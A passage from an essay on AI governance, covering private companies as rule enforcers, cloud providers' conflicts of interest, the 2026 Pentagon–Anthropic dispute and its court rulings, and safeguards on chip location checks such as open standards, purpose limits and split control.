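Many of the proposed checks would give a private company work that a regulator might otherwise do. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) calls such a company an "enforcer-firm". For example, US regulators have required Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards and Citibank to audit call centres for deceptive sales practices. An enforcer-firm punishes offenders mainly by no longer doing business with them, which can be devastating.

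Van Loo warns that a badly designed version of this arrangement would create a large area of "unaccountable authority". A government agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and take comments from the public, but a company can put the same rule into a contract without doing either. Courts are also unlikely to overturn the company's decisions. But enforcer-firms may know more than regulators about the businesses they deal with, and are often easier to supervise because a regulator already oversees them. Van Loo doesn't endorse or reject the model, which he considers too new for strong conclusions.

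Cloud providers would have conflicts of interest as enforcer-firms. Facebook can police app developers partly because they depend on it more than it depends on them, but a cloud provider earns its money from the AI developers it would oversee, so it may go easy on its biggest customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI, so requiring them to question customers about training runs could give them information about competitors. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the sensitive details itself and telling the provider only whether to proceed.

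### When the state depends on its gatekeeper

A government that relies on a company to enforce its rules may come to need that company for other things. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) observe that a provider can be "both chokepoint and dependency" and can refuse to enforce a disputed order. Their paper analyses a hypothetical system by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

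The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is an example of this dependence, although it concerned military use of a model, not enforcing rules on others. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that Anthropic insisted Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed six months to move Anthropic's work to another provider. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

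The Pentagon could move away from Anthropic, but not quickly. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's ability to refuse was therefore real but temporary. The government also had leverage, since it could threaten Anthropic's business with every military contractor. A smaller country that depends on a foreign provider has much less leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI systems.

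### Safeguards on the gatekeeper

Supporters of location checks propose that companies hold the data and disclose it only when they find evidence of diversion. No such scheme is operating yet for AI chips, but the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act has already extended the proposed reporting requirement to chips that don't respond. This would give the government information about more innocent owners. SWIFT's experience shows that leaving data with a company offers little protection if officials can subpoena it. The law would have to limit both what the company must report and what the government can demand.

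Open standards have a better record, as the public certificate logs show. Clipper relied on a secret cipher, which the government published only in 1998, after it had abandoned the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location software would be transparent and under the owner's control, but this is still a proposal. Openness helps people detect a secret change of purpose, but it doesn't prevent a government from openly ordering one.

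A law can limit a check to a narrow purpose, but the limit only works if officials have no other power that achieves the same result. The disclaimer in the June 2026 executive order didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic. A purpose limit should therefore restrict how the check's data and equipment can be used under other laws. The law could also include an expiry date, so that legislators have to reapprove the check every few years. This would restore some of the consent that an automatic check removes.

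Anthropic's appeal to the courts has had mixed results. Six months after Hegseth's order, Judge Rita Lin struck down the company's supply-chain designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without proper process, as Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports. She had already granted a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court in Washington refused to halt the Pentagon's restrictions in a parallel case. After Lin's final ruling, a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A company with less money might not have survived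 long enough to win.

Splitting control among several parties can prevent misuse by any one of them. Suppose two agencies must both approve each request for access, and each would wrongly approve 5% of improper requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of improper requests get through. But if both agencies obey the same president, an order from the president could get an improper request past both. Clipper had this weakness, since federal agencies were to hold both shares of each key. Splitting control also means that more proper requests are refused. If each agency wrongly refuses 5% of them, almost 10% fail.

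Chrome's 2018 rule on certificate timestamps split control between log operators. For AI, comparable ideas are still proposals. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests putting checks in AI hardware under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but lists the protection of civil liberties among the problems still to solve. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access, but admit that such guarantees are never fully credible, which is why Europe built its own satellite system despite decades of alliance with the United States.
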